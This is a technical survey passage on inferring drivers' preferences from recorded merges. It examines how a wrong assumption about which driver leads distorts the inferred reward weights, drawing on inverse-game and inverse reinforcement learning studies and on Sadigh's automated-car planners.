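That test had only one unknown number, and the model moved straight towards the truth. A traffic analyst revising an interaction model doesn't know which changes would bring it closer to the truth.

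### Is the wrong order of moves a small error?

The quantity $D$ compares predictions at the true weights. With both weights at 1, the simultaneous-move model predicts that M will speed up by 3.33 metres, but under the true model, in which M leads, M speeds up by 2 metres. If M's actual speed-up varies around the intended one with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, $D$ is about 3.6 for M's action, and M's typical behaviour is about 35 times as probable under the true model as under the simultaneous-move one. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, $D$ is 0.22 and the ratio is only 1.25. Assuming the wrong order of moves is therefore a smaller error when drivers are more erratic.

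The analyst can't determine $D$ from the quality of the fit. The simultaneous-move model predicts behaviour perfectly with the fitted weights of 0.5 and 1, but incorrectly with the true weights, which the analyst doesn't know.

Log-concavity is also doubtful for two drivers. In the simultaneous-move model, if T's weight is 1, M speeds up by $10\,\theta_M/(2+\theta_M)$ metres. This changes a lot as $\theta_M$ rises from a low value but hardly at all once $\theta_M$ is high, because M is already closing most of the gap. With a fixed scatter, the log-probability of the observed 2 metres is no longer concave once $\theta_M$ exceeds 1.75. Limiting the weights to a plausible range would partly fix this.

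Games with more than one equilibrium are harder to repair. In the go-or-yield game, suppose the analyst assumes that drivers settle on the equilibrium with the highest total reward. If T's reward for giving way fell from −2.9 to −3.1, the predicted outcome would switch from M going to M waiting. The predicted probability of M going would jump, and a function that jumps like this isn't concave.

Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on $D$ for people who are wrong about how their surroundings respond. This is the closest their theory comes to addressing the order of moves, since M can regard T as part of the surroundings. A leading M expects T to brake half a metre less for each extra metre M gains, while an M who moves simultaneously expects no reaction. But the formula for the limit adds up differences in the probabilities of what happens next. If M is certain of the outcome under both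 models, any difference between the two predicted gaps, even a centimetre, counts as the largest possible. The formula then multiplies that difference by 25,000 times the largest reward, given the five actions and the discount rate of their grid worlds, which makes the limit too loose to be useful for a merge.

### Small mistakes about how the other driver reacts

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which misspecifications are harmless. If the analyst assumes noisily rational choice and wants the inferred reward function to rank all possible ways of behaving correctly, a wrong value of the noise coefficient $\beta$ does no harm, but any other misspecification can. If the analyst only needs to know which behaviour is best, the inference still works as long as the person is always most likely to take the best action. An analyst who assumes perfectly optimal choice has no such protection against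 misspecification.

Under every standard model of behaviour, a wrong assumption about how the surroundings respond can distort the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, where two functions rank all behaviour identically, to 1. However small the mistake about the surroundings, for some reward functions the estimate ends up about 0.5 from the truth, which makes the two nearly unrelated. The same holds for a mistake about how much the person discounts the future.

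A merge shows how a tiny error in the model of behaviour can mislead reward inference. Suppose the merging driver, M, expects the other driver, T, to yield 90% of the time. M's decisions to go or wait then depend only on the average reward from going. Suppose also that M could be either moderate or extreme, and that going gives an extreme driver 100 units more than a moderate one if T yields and 900 units less if T doesn't. At 90% the differences cancel ($0.9 \times 100 = 0.1 \times 900$), so the two types behave identically. At 89%, going is worth 10 units less on average to the extreme driver than to the moderate one. So if M is extreme and the analyst wrongly believes that M expected 89%, the analyst can overestimate M's average reward from going at those odds by 10 units, easily enough to reverse M's apparent preference between going and waiting.

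Few traffic analysts would consider a driver that extreme. Skalse and Abate accept that narrowing the set of possible reward functions can remove the damaging cases, as long as the true one stays in the set. In the hand-solved merge, each driver has only one weight, and the simultaneous-move model understates M's weight by a factor of $1+\theta_T$. The error can be large, but it never makes M appear to dislike a safe gap. In the go-or-yield game, every outcome has a separate reward, and assuming the wrong order of moves did reverse a preference, making T appear to want M to come in.

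Skalse and Abate also criticise the bound that Hong and colleagues proved. They argue that real data seldom single out one reward function and that log-concavity is a "rather opaque" condition. Ordinary distance between parameters can also mislead, because a reward function multiplied by a very small number lies close to its own negative, though the two rank all behaviour in opposite orders.

The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues put an upper limit on the average error under certain conditions, and Skalse and Abate show how little anyone can guarantee without those conditions. Two interacting drivers probably don't meet them, so the guarantee doesn't apply, but neither set of results shows how large the error will usually be.

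### The wrong kind of driver

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied typical errors by simulating people with known biases, such as short-sightedness or overestimating their control over events. They compared an analyst who knew the bias with one who assumed noisy rationality. In 20 small, randomly generated decision problems, wrongly assuming noisy rationality could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Ambiguity alone can't make inference worse than the initial guess on average, because an analyst with the right model does at least as well.

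In their driving simulation, a driver wants to join the right-hand lane, where two cars are travelling at a constant speed that is slower than the driver likes. The analyst knows how many steps ahead the driver plans and starts by treating four possible weights on speed as equally likely. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight, so the analyst learns almost nothing about it. A driver who plans three steps ahead overtakes by leaving the road if they care a lot about speed, and merges if they care less. Because the behaviour now depends on the weight, the analyst's score is equivalent to giving the true weight a probability of about 50%, up from 25%.

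The short-sighted driver's reward is therefore easier to infer, provided that the analyst knows the driver is short-sighted. Chan and colleagues found that assuming noisy rationality instead made the inference much worse in the driving simulation too. The simulation can't test assumptions about the order of moves, though, because the other cars never react.

They found that analysts who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did better than those who assumed noisy rationality. By analogy, knowing that M leads might be more useful than knowing exactly what M believes about T. The hand-solved merge gives mixed support for this. When a leading M wrongly believes that T's weight is 3, the leader-follower model estimates a weight of 0.25 and the simultaneous-move model 0.125. The true weight is 1, so assuming the right order helps. But if M wrongly believes that T won't brake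 at all, M speeds up by 5 metres and T brakes by 2.5. The leader-follower model then infers a weight of 4 and the simultaneous-move model a weight of 2, so assuming the right order makes the estimate worse.

### Options the follower never had

An analyst can also be wrong about what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper ones. An analyst who assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packets and high prices.

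Freedman and colleagues sorted mistakes about a person's available options by how the real and assumed options overlap and by where the best option lies. They then simulated each type of mistake in four grid worlds and measured regret, the reward lost by acting on what was inferred from the assumed options instead of the real ones. The worst type had an average regret of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7, while the next worst averaged 0.23. In the worst type, the real and assumed options overlap only partly, and the best option is one the analyst wrongly assumes the person has. The person may then choose the best option they really have, which is the worst of those the analyst assumes, and the analyst concludes that they want the opposite of what they really want.

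This happens when an analyst mistakes a follower for a leader. M was already coming in, so T could only brake or nearly crash, and T braked. The analyst instead assumes that T could either brake or drive on while M waited, and so concludes that T prefers braking, although T would have liked driving on best.

The reverse mistake, taking a leader for a follower, is of a milder type. If T led and let M in out of kindness, but the analyst takes T for a follower, T's favourite outcome is among both the options T had and the options the analyst thinks T had. Mistakes of this type had an average regret close to zero, although single cases reached 1.17. This agrees with the go-or-yield game, where the same mistake was the less harmful one. The regret values come from randomly drawn options in grid worlds, so at most the ranking of the mistakes applies to traffic.

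Some of the regrets were negative, meaning the mistaken inference happened to lead to better actions than the correct one. *When the Correct Model Fails* describes a similar effect in planning, where a leader with wrong beliefs about the follower can end up with a lower cost than one with correct beliefs.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set of assumed options. That wouldn't be enough to correct an analyst who wrongly believes that T led. If the analyst added the near-collision to T's assumed options, they would correctly infer that T dislikes near-collisions, but they would still have to attribute T's frequent yielding to a preference for letting M in. To avoid this, the analyst needs to remove an option that T didn't have, which requires knowing who led.

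### What noisy choices reveal

Noise in people's choices reduces ambiguity about their rewards. A perfectly rational T facing an incoming M brakes every time, whether braking is better by 2 units or by 20. A noisy T with $\beta = 1$ brakes 88% of the time if the difference is 2 units and practically always if it is 20, so the frequency of braking shows how strong the preference is.

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a method for a leader to learn a follower's rewards. A leader who has $m$ actions and can observe how often the follower chooses each response can learn these rewards by trying $m$ different strategies, however many actions the follower has. Earlier methods for perfectly rational followers could need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

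In practice the leader sees individual responses and has to estimate their frequencies. The number of responses needed is inversely proportional to the probability of the follower's rarest action, so a follower who is almost perfectly rational is hard to learn from. Very erratic followers also slowed learning in Wu and colleagues' simulations. The method requires a leader who can choose its strategies and who knows the follower's $\beta$. Wu and colleagues tested it only on artificial games, in some cases with ten million responses, which is much more data than a camera above an on-ramp provides.

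Even under ideal conditions, part of the follower's reward function stays hidden. The leader can learn how much T prefers braking to holding speed, both when M goes and when M waits. It can't learn how T compares letting M in with driving past while M waits, because a follower never faces that choice. Wu and colleagues prove that this gap makes no difference to the leader's best strategy, but it matters to a researcher interested in courtesy, because that comparison would show whether T was glad to let M in. If T follows, the recordings can't answer that question. An analyst who wrongly assumes that T leads will still get a definite figure in favour of letting M in. More recordings make that figure more precise, but neither they nor noise in the drivers' choices correct the error.

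The number of unknown weights also matters. Bergerault and colleagues note that against one fixed leader strategy, a follower with $n$ actions provides at most $n-1$ independent equations for the weights. A through driver who can only yield or hold speed provides one equation. To recover ten weights from such choices, an analyst would need to observe at least ten different strategies from merging cars.

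Other recent work on multiple agents also deals largely with ambiguity. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that different equilibria of the same game can be worth different amounts to the players, a complication that doesn't arise with a single decision-maker. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which noisy equilibrium play determines the rewards in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Merging isn't zero-sum, because both drivers lose in a crash. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates the players' level of noise along with the rewards, after fixing the overall scale of the reward parameters.

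*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) studies a setting closer to real driving, because its agents can care about each other's rewards. Observing an agent in different groups reduces the ambiguity about its rewards, much as a new partner did in the merge example solved by hand, but some ambiguity can remain if the agent isn't purely selfish.

These results assume that the type of equilibrium is known, which is the assumption most in doubt for drivers. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026), which applies its methods to simulated traffic, calls the choice of equilibrium concept a central challenge and notes that drivers may coordinate in ways a strict Nash model doesn't predict. One alternative is correlated equilibrium, where players' actions can depend on a shared signal, which at a merge might be a flashing indicator.

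In general, behaviour alone can't identify both the reward function and the behavioural model, because, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) explains, the same behaviour usually fits many pairs of the two. The two-partner calculation in the hand-solved merge recovered both the order of moves and M's weight only because it was restricted to a single narrow family of models. *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes collecting behaviour in tasks where the rewards are already known and learning from it how behaviour and rewards are related. Those rewards are hard to obtain for real drivers, but the researcher sets them for simulated ones.

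## Tests on simulated drivers whose preferences are known

With simulated drivers, a researcher can choose the reward weights, record the resulting driving, infer the weights from the recording and measure the error. The researcher also chooses how the simulated drivers take each other into account. A simulation can expose a wrong interaction model only if the drivers follow a different model from the one the researcher assumes when inferring the weights. If the two models are the same, the test shows only how well the estimation copes with noise and missing data.

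### How an inverse-game solver works

An inverse-game solver starts with a guess at the drivers' weights. It solves the game for those weights, compares the resulting trajectories with the recorded ones, adjusts the weights to shrink the difference, and repeats until no small adjustment helps.

The hand-solved merge is small enough to follow the steps. M led, both true weights were 1, and the recording shows M speeding up by 2 metres and T braking by 4. Suppose the analyst assumes simultaneous moves. For any pair of weights, the solution of that game is

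$$x = \frac{\theta_M D}{1+\theta_M+\theta_T}, \qquad y = \frac{\theta_T D}{1+\theta_M+\theta_T}$$

If the analyst first guesses that both weights are 1, the game predicts 3.33 metres from each driver. M did less and T did more, so the solver lowers M's weight and raises T's.

| Stage | $\theta_M$ | $\theta_T$ | Predicted $x$ and $y$ | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 1 | 1 | 3.33 and 3.33 | 2.22 |
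| After one adjustment | 0.63 | 1.30 | 2.15 and 4.43 | 0.21 |
| At the end | 0.5 | 1 | 2 and 4 | 0 |

The fit is now perfect, but M's weight is half what it should be. More rounds can't correct this, because every round compares the recording with a solution of the simultaneous-move game.

There is no such formula for cars that steer and accelerate over many seconds, so a computer has to search for the game's solution at every guess of the weights. The loop can also stop at weights that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall, and then the answer depends on the first guess.

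### Open-loop drivers and noisy recordings

In *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021) avoid solving the game again for each guess at the weights. They write the equilibrium as a set of equations requiring that no driver could lower their own cost by a small change in steering or acceleration while the other driver's plan stays fixed. A standard optimiser then searches for the combination of weights and movements that satisfies the equations and makes the recorded positions most probable.

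Peters and colleagues' first test has two simulated cars, each trying to reach a point opposite its start without hitting the other. Each car's cost function has five terms: distance from the goal near the end of the interaction, closeness to the other car, speed, turning and acceleration. The cars play an open-loop simultaneous-move game. The researchers added noise to the resulting 25-second interaction 40 times at each of 22 levels, producing 880 recordings. The estimators had to infer the weights on these terms from one recording at a time, given either both cars' positions, headings and speeds or only their positions and headings.

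Peters and colleagues adapted the rival, two-step estimator from earlier work. It first smooths the recording into a plausible set of movements, ignoring the game, and then looks for the weights that come closest to satisfying the equilibrium equations for those movements. Both estimators recovered the true weights without noise, but the two-step estimator got worse quickly with noise. In 104 of the 880 cases, it produced weights for which Peters and colleagues could not solve the game, and the number rose to 218 when the speeds were missing. The joint estimator never produced such weights.

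Both estimators assume the same interaction model, even though the two-step estimator treats each driver separately, as responding to the other car's smoothed trajectory. This gives the right answer on clean data because each driver in an open-loop simultaneous-move game best-responds to the path the other car actually takes. For the same reason, the formula for T's weight in the hand-solved merge was identical under simultaneous moves and under the known-trajectory assumption. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of estimating movements and weights together, but doesn't test what happens when the analyst is wrong about what the drivers expect of each other.

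In 2023, Peters and colleagues extended the method to interactions still in progress. The estimators were given between 5 and 15 steps of a 25-step game and predicted the next 10. The joint estimator did better with 5 steps of data than the two-step estimator did with 15.

In one of their cases, an assumption about when the interaction ends distorts the gap weight. A car turns left early to keep clear of another car that it will meet after the recording stops. The joint estimator assumes that the interaction continues beyond the recording, so it can explain the turn by a modest dislike of closeness. The two-step estimator assumes that the game ends with the recording, while the cars are still far apart, so it can explain the turn only by an extreme dislike of closeness. It then wrongly predicts that the cars will hurry away from each other. An analyst who cuts recordings of merges short could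 likewise overestimate the gap weight of a driver who simply brakes early.

Peters and colleagues also simulated five cars on a motorway, each with a preferred lane and speed. The joint estimator was again more accurate than the two-step estimator. Hiding the speeds changed the two-step estimator's error in the weights only slightly, but changed its error in the reconstructed trajectories a lot. Some weights affect the cars' paths much more than others do, so a small average error in the weights can accompany a large error in the trajectories, or vice versa. Studies that report only one of these errors therefore don't show how large the other is.

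### Feedback drivers and an open-loop analyst

Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations and Incomplete Trajectories*, let the drivers and the analyst use different models. They simulated a feedback game, in which drivers react to each other at every step, and then inferred the weights both with a new solver that assumes feedback play and with the joint estimator from 2021, which assumes open-loop play.

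Players with the same preferences can behave differently in feedback and open-loop games. In one chase, for example, the first player wants to bring the second to a fixed point, and the second wants to catch the first. In a feedback game, the first player can lure the second there because the second reacts to the first's movements. In an open-loop game, the first player treats the second's whole path as already set, so moving can't help. Since moving also takes effort, the first player's best plan is to stand still.

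This also happens outside the chase. Rowold (2023), in *A Preview of Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories in Racing Scenarios*, points out that the open-loop and feedback solutions for a single driver are the same as long as nothing unexpected happens, but with two or more drivers they can be entirely different even then.

The main test in Li and colleagues is a motorway version of the chase, which they call platooning. A guiding car wants to bring a second car into a target lane, and the second car wants to line up behind it. With $p$ for a car's sideways position, $p^*$ for the target lane, $v$ for speed and $u$ for steering and acceleration, the costs at each step are

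$$C_{\text{guide}} = \theta_1\, p_{\text{guide}}^2 + \theta_2\,(p_{\text{second}}-p^*)^2 + \|u_{\text{guide}}\|^2$$

$$C_{\text{second}} = \theta_3\,(p_{\text{second}}-p_{\text{guide}})^2 + \theta_4\,(v_{\text{second}}-1)^2 + \|u_{\text{second}}\|^2$$

The guiding car's true weights are [0, 8, 4, 4]. Its reward puts no weight on its own lane ($\theta_1 = 0$) and a large weight on the other car's ($\theta_2 = 8$). Both cars choose at the same moment in every step, so the guiding car is not a leader in the Stackelberg sense, despite its name.

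In these formulas, the open-loop solver treats the second car's path as fixed, so the guiding car's steering can't change $p_{\text{second}}$, and its best plan is the same whether $\theta_2$ is 0, 8 or 80. An open-loop analyst therefore can't infer from any recording that the weight is 8, and has to attribute any steering by the guiding car to $\theta_1$, a preference about its own lane that it doesn't actually have. In the simulated scenario, the guiding car starts in the target lane, with the second car one unit to the side. Under feedback play, the guiding car has a reason to swing a little past the lane to draw the other car across sooner, whereas under open-loop play it would drive straight on.

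Li and colleagues made the data difficult in other ways too. Each drive lasts 40 steps. In the harder version, the cars' speeds are missing, and so are steps 11 to 19, as if something had blocked the camera. The solver also has to estimate where the cars started. They used ten noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.004 to 0.04.

Their feedback solver follows the loop from the hand-solved merge, with the starting state as an extra unknown. In each round, it solves the game, adjusts the starting state, solves the game again and adjusts the weights. To solve the game, the solver approximates it near the current trajectories with a simpler game that has linear motion and quadratic costs. It solves the simpler game exactly, then makes a new approximation around the resulting trajectories and repeats.

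To compare the two sets of inferred weights, Li and colleagues put each back into the feedback game and measured how far the cars' paths were from the true ones. They used the original starting positions and random new ones that neither solver had seen. The new positions are a stronger test, because wrong weights can reproduce one recording by chance. The feedback solver's weights gave smaller errors for both sets of positions, with full and incomplete recordings, and this advantage lasted as the noise increased. These errors are all distances between trajectories, and the paper doesn't report how far either set of weights was from [0, 8, 4, 4]. The motorway results from Peters and colleagues are a reason not to infer the errors in the weights from the errors in the trajectories.

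A three-car version, in which the second car must also avoid a third, gave the same ranking. The collision term in that version caused numerical trouble for the open-loop solver, and Li and colleagues added a small penalty on large weights. Some of the solver's error there may therefore come from numerical problems rather than the wrong assumption. The two solvers also use different algorithms. Rowold's racing study separates the effect of the assumption more cleanly because it uses one algorithm and one set of costs for both kinds of play and changes only what the drivers know, but it plans trajectories and doesn't infer weights. Li and colleagues didn't test the reverse mistake of fitting open-loop drivers with the feedback solver.

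Their experiment tests a mismatch of information within simultaneous play, not a difference between leader-follower and simultaneous moves. It is still relevant to that comparison because the open-loop solver, like the simultaneous-move analyst of the hand-solved merge, leaves out the effect of one driver's movements on the other's response. But a feedback player anticipates its effect only on the other driver's later choices, whereas a Stackelberg leader also anticipates its effect on the current one.

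A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that simulates leader-follower driving and fits it with a simultaneous-move model, or the reverse. The closest substitute is Yoon's simulation of firms entering markets, where assuming the wrong order of moves caused large errors. However, each firm made only one yes-or-no choice.

### Two pairs of drivers with one recording

Even an analyst who correctly assumes feedback play may not find the right weights. Li and colleagues prove this with a two-player game in which both players push the same quantity towards zero. Here the quantity can be $z$, the amount by which the gap between two cars is wrong. At each of two decisions the drivers change it by $u_1$ and $u_2$. Leaving out a common factor of one half, their costs at each step are

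$$Q_1 z^2 + u_1^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q_2 z^2 + 2u_2^2$$

with no effort at the final step. The true gap weights are $Q_1 = Q_2 = 1$.

When each driver responds optimally to the other at the last decision, a fraction $2/(2+2Q_1+Q_2)$ of the error remains. This fraction is 2/5 for the true weights and for any other pair with $2Q_1+Q_2=3$, so the last decision only narrows the weights to a line. Both drivers take the last decision into account when making the first, so the first decision gives a second condition on the weights. Two points on the line satisfy this condition, the true pair (1, 1) and the false pair (½, 2).

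For a gap that starts out wrong by 10 metres, the two pairs behave as follows.

| | Corrections at first decision (drivers 1 and 2) | Error left | Corrections at second decision (drivers 1 and 2) | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1 and 1 | 4.49 and 2.11 | 3.40 | 1.36 and 0.68 | 1.36 |
| Weights ½ and 2 | 2.11 and 4.49 | 3.40 | 0.68 and 1.36 | 1.36 |

Driver 2's weight on effort is twice driver 1's, so the true gap weights relative to effort are 1 for driver 1 and ½ for driver 2. The false pair swaps these values. The gap depends only on the sum of the two drivers' corrections, so it closes in the same way whichever driver corrects more. Because everything scales with the initial error, recordings from other starting gaps don't help distinguish the two pairs, just as changing the desired gap $D$ didn't help in the hand-solved merge.

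An analyst who can see each car's own movements could tell the two pairs apart at once, because the individual corrections differ. The proof covers recordings of the shared state, which at a merge would mean only the distance between the cars. Most traffic recordings track each car separately, so this exact case shouldn't arise in them. But the proof does show that fixing the overall scale of the weights isn't always enough to make them unique, since the false pair isn't a multiple of the true one.

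Weights between the two answers also fit worse, so a solver that makes small adjustments may settle on whichever answer it approaches first. Li and colleagues suggest penalising large weights, which reduces the number of equally good answers. In this example the penalty correctly favours (1, 1), but it would favour (1, 1) just as much if the real drivers had weights of ½ and 2.

### Inferring who leads

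Other methods infer the order of moves. Khan and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions*, estimate from moment to moment which of two drivers is the Stackelberg leader. They warn against assuming that the car in front leads. A driver who is being tailgated might give way, or might slow down knowing that the tailgater won't risk a crash. Which driver leads depends on how much each cares about safety and comfort.

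The method keeps a large collection of hypotheses, each pairing a possible state of the two cars with a possible leader. At every step it solves a leader-follower game for each hypothesis and predicts where the cars should now be. Hypotheses that predict the measured positions well gain weight, and the method drops the poor ones. Between steps, the leader in a hypothesis can change with a small probability. The estimated probability that a driver leads is the share of surviving hypotheses in which that driver is the leader. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the probability of leading shifts from the car in front to the one passing it. The results in simulated driving generally matched what one would expect from right of way.

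Khan and Fridovich-Keil assume that the analyst already knows both drivers' costs and sees their steering and acceleration directly, with noise only in the cars' state. In the hand-solved merge, knowing the costs makes it easy to identify the leader from one recording. If both weights are known to be 1, M contributes 2 metres and T contributes 4 when M leads, while M contributes 4 and T contributes 2 when T leads.

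If the supposed weights are wrong, the analyst can infer the wrong leader from the same recording. Suppose M led and both true weights are 1, but the analyst believes that M's weight is 0.5 and T's is 1.5. With those weights, the model predicts exactly the recorded 2 and 4 metres if T leads, but 0.74 and 5.56 metres if M leads, so the analyst would name T with great confidence. Inferring the leader from known rewards therefore does not solve the joint problem, in which both the rewards and the order of moves are unknown. Khan and Fridovich-Keil say that further work may be needed to confirm that a computer can infer both at once in reasonable time. Even with unlimited computing time, several combinations of leader and weights would still fit a single merge of this kind.

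The method also has no hypothesis for simultaneous moves, so it always treats one of the two drivers as the leader. With weights of 1 for M and 3 for T, simultaneous play gives contributions of 2 and 6 metres. If the measurement of each contribution has a standard deviation of half a metre, and the two drivers are considered equally likely to lead beforehand, a one-shot version of the method would give M a 75% probability of leading, even though neither driver led. An analyst who wants to test whether drivers lead at all has to include a hypothesis that they move simultaneously.

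Their program for solving leader-follower games could generate merges with known weights. Fitting those merges with the joint estimator from Peters and colleagues, whose code is public, would be the experiment that the search did not find.

### Provoking an informative response

The leader can also choose its movements to learn about the follower. *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the leader a short list of possible cost functions for the follower. The leader predicts how the follower would respond under each one and picks the movement that makes the two most similar predictions as different as possible. After watching the response, it updates the probability of each candidate and plans again.

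In the hand-solved merge, for example, suppose M leads and knows that T's weight is 0.5, 1 or 3. If M speeds up by 8 metres, the three types of driver brake by 0.67, 1 and 1.5 metres, which are hard to tell apart in noisy data. If M doesn't speed up, they brake by 3.33, 5 and 7.5 metres. M learns most by leaving the whole gap to T, which M would not normally do. During the inference, Ward and colleagues likewise replace the leader's usual goal for the two trajectories with the goal of telling the candidates apart.

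Ward and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulations of each of two games, comparing the movements it chose for the leader with random ones. In the first game, a follower chases one of three small robots that the leader controls, and the leader has to work out which one. The method sends the robots in different directions. In the second, the leader is a driving assistant that suggests a trajectory, and the follower is a driver who goes slower than suggested, as suggested, or faster. In the chase, the leader's probabilities approached the truth much faster with the method, and the errors were smaller by orders of magnitude. In the driving game, the method was clearly better only after the first six seconds. Ward and colleagues attribute this partly to the road's edges, which restrict what the leader can suggest.

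A merging driver can experiment even less, because the other car is in the way. The method doesn't yet include collision avoidance, and it assumes linear motion and a follower who doesn't try to deceive. The leader is chosen in advance, and the follower receives the leader's planned trajectory before responding, so the setup guarantees the known-trajectory assumption.

Two later papers relax other parts of the set-up. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025), the leader knows the form of the follower's cost function but not its parameters, and learns them over repeated games without a list of candidates. *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (2025) divides the interaction into episodes. In each episode, the leader acts, observes the follower's response and updates its estimate. In both papers, the same player leads throughout.

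This kind of probing can fail if the leader wrongly assumes that T is a follower. Suppose T has a weight of 0.5 but always plans as if M will hold its speed, so it brakes by 3.33 metres whatever M does. If M holds its speed, the leader correctly infers a weight of 0.5. If M speeds up by 6 metres, the three types of follower should brake by 1.33, 2 and 3 metres, so T looks most like the type with a weight of 3. A leader who tried both movements would see the inferred weight change from 0.5 to 3, a strong sign that T isn't following. But a method that only divides probability among the three types of follower will still settle on one of them.

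## Cars that plan as if the human driver follows

A mistake about who follows does little harm in a simulation, but a car on the road might act on it. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) planned an automated car's movements on the assumption that human drivers follow, and tested the car with people in a driving simulator.

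Sadigh and colleagues wanted to improve on cars that predict where a human driver will go and then stay out of the way. On a poster about their planner, they compare two automated cars changing lanes near a human driver. The car that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind the human. The other merges in front because its planner predicts that the human will brake.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combines this planner with one that probes the human driver. Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the mathematics and experiments behind both.

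### Planning through the human's response

Write $u_A$ for the automated car's planned trajectory and $u_H$ for the human's. The planner solves one optimisation inside another:

$$u_A^* = \arg\max_{u_A} R_A\big(u_A,\,u_H^*(u_A)\big), \qquad u_H^*(u_A) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_A,u_H)$$

The inner problem, on the right, finds the human's best response to a given plan. The outer problem finds the plan whose predicted response is best for the car. This makes the car a Stackelberg leader and the human a follower who knows the car's trajectory.

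To improve a plan, the computer needs to know how the human's response would change if the plan changed slightly. At the human's best response, the slope of $R_H$ with respect to the human's own action is zero. If the car's plan shifts, the response has to shift by just enough to keep that slope at zero, which gives

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_A} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_A}$$

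In the hand-solved merge, this formula gives $-\theta_T/(1+\theta_T)$, the same $dy/dx$ as before. The planner uses the formula to adjust the whole plan step by step. This finds the best plan near the starting guess, but that may not be the best plan overall.

The car plans a short time ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again from the new positions. Sadigh starts with a person who predicts the car's next movements from its past ones, then assumes that this prediction matches the car's actual plan, arguing that people can extrapolate well enough over so short a time.

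Sadigh gives two reasons for not solving a full game in which each side is unsure of the other's reward function. First, no known method could solve such a game for continuous steering and acceleration, and even versions with a few discrete actions take too much computation. Second, people don't work out equilibria in everyday tasks, and if they did, it would be unclear which one they would choose. The second reason counts against the simultaneous-move model but doesn't show that people follow. A driver can edge forward out of habit, expecting others to give way, without solving any game. Sadigh accepts that the follower model would fail in adversarial situations but defends it as useful for ordinary driving.

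### Learning the reward from cars that could not react

The human's reward function is a weighted sum of five features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed, heading and closeness to the other car. The closeness penalty is stretched along the other car's direction of travel, so being close behind or in front is penalized more than being equally close at the side. Sadigh estimated the weights with the noisily rational choice rule, taking the other cars' trajectories as given. Planning with the learned reward relies on the same assumption.

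The demonstrations came from a single human driver in a simulator, surrounded by automated cars that followed precomputed routes. Those cars could not brake to let the driver in or speed up to close a gap, so the driver had no response to exploit and could not lead. In the hand-solved merge, this makes $dy/dx$ zero for M, so the leader's condition and the simultaneous-move condition are the same, and $x/s$ is the right estimate of M's weight under both.

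Precomputing the other cars' routes is a good way to keep the order of moves from distorting the inferred reward, provided the driver knows that those cars won't react. Suppose M wrongly expects T to respond with a weight of 1. M then speeds up by 2 metres, T's precomputed route contributes nothing, and the shortfall is 8 metres. The analyst infers a weight of 0.25 for M instead of the true weight of 1. A driver who spends some time among such cars will probably notice that they never give way, and the error should then disappear.

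But demonstrations like these can't show whether people follow when the other car can react. The planner's response model relies on Sadigh's argument about short horizons and everyday behaviour, not on the training data. The planner also applies one person's weights to everyone it encounters.

### Ten drivers and three manoeuvres

Sadigh tested the planner on ten people who had held a driving licence for at least two years. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals and saw the road from above. In the control condition, the automated car had a reward function similar to the one learned from the human. In the experimental condition, Sadigh added a term that rewarded some effect on the human driver, without specifying how the car should achieve it.

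| Effect rewarded | What the car did | What the drivers did | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human slows down | Merged in front | Drove more slowly | F(1, 160) = 228.54 |
| Human moves left or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved to the rewarded side | F(2, 227) = 55.58 |
| Human crosses a junction first | Backed up slightly | Crossed first more often | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41 |

All three effects were significant at $p < 0.0001$. The drivers moved in the intended direction, though less precisely than a simulated driver who matched the planner's model.

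The results show that the car can influence people, but they are weak evidence about whether the inferred weights are right. Almost everyone brakes when a car pulls in front of them. In the hand-solved merge, any positive gap weight makes T brake more when M does less, so a planner with quite wrong weights would still correctly predict the direction of the effect.

The results don't show that people knew the car's plan. A driver who noticed the car only once it started to move over, and then braked, would also have slowed down. Both conditions used the same model of the human and differed only in the car's objective. To test the follower assumption, Sadigh would have had to compare its predictions with those of another response model. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* makes one such comparison and finds that the planner is more efficient than one that treats the human as a moving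 obstacle. That supports assuming that the human reacts to the car, but not that the human foresees its plan as a follower would.

### Probing for attention

One person's weights can't fit every driver, so Sadigh's second planner learns about the human during the encounter. It starts with a probability for each of a few possible reward functions, here one for an attentive driver and one for a distracted driver, and updates these probabilities after each human action. The car's own reward is

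$$\lambda\,\big(H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})\big) + r_A$$

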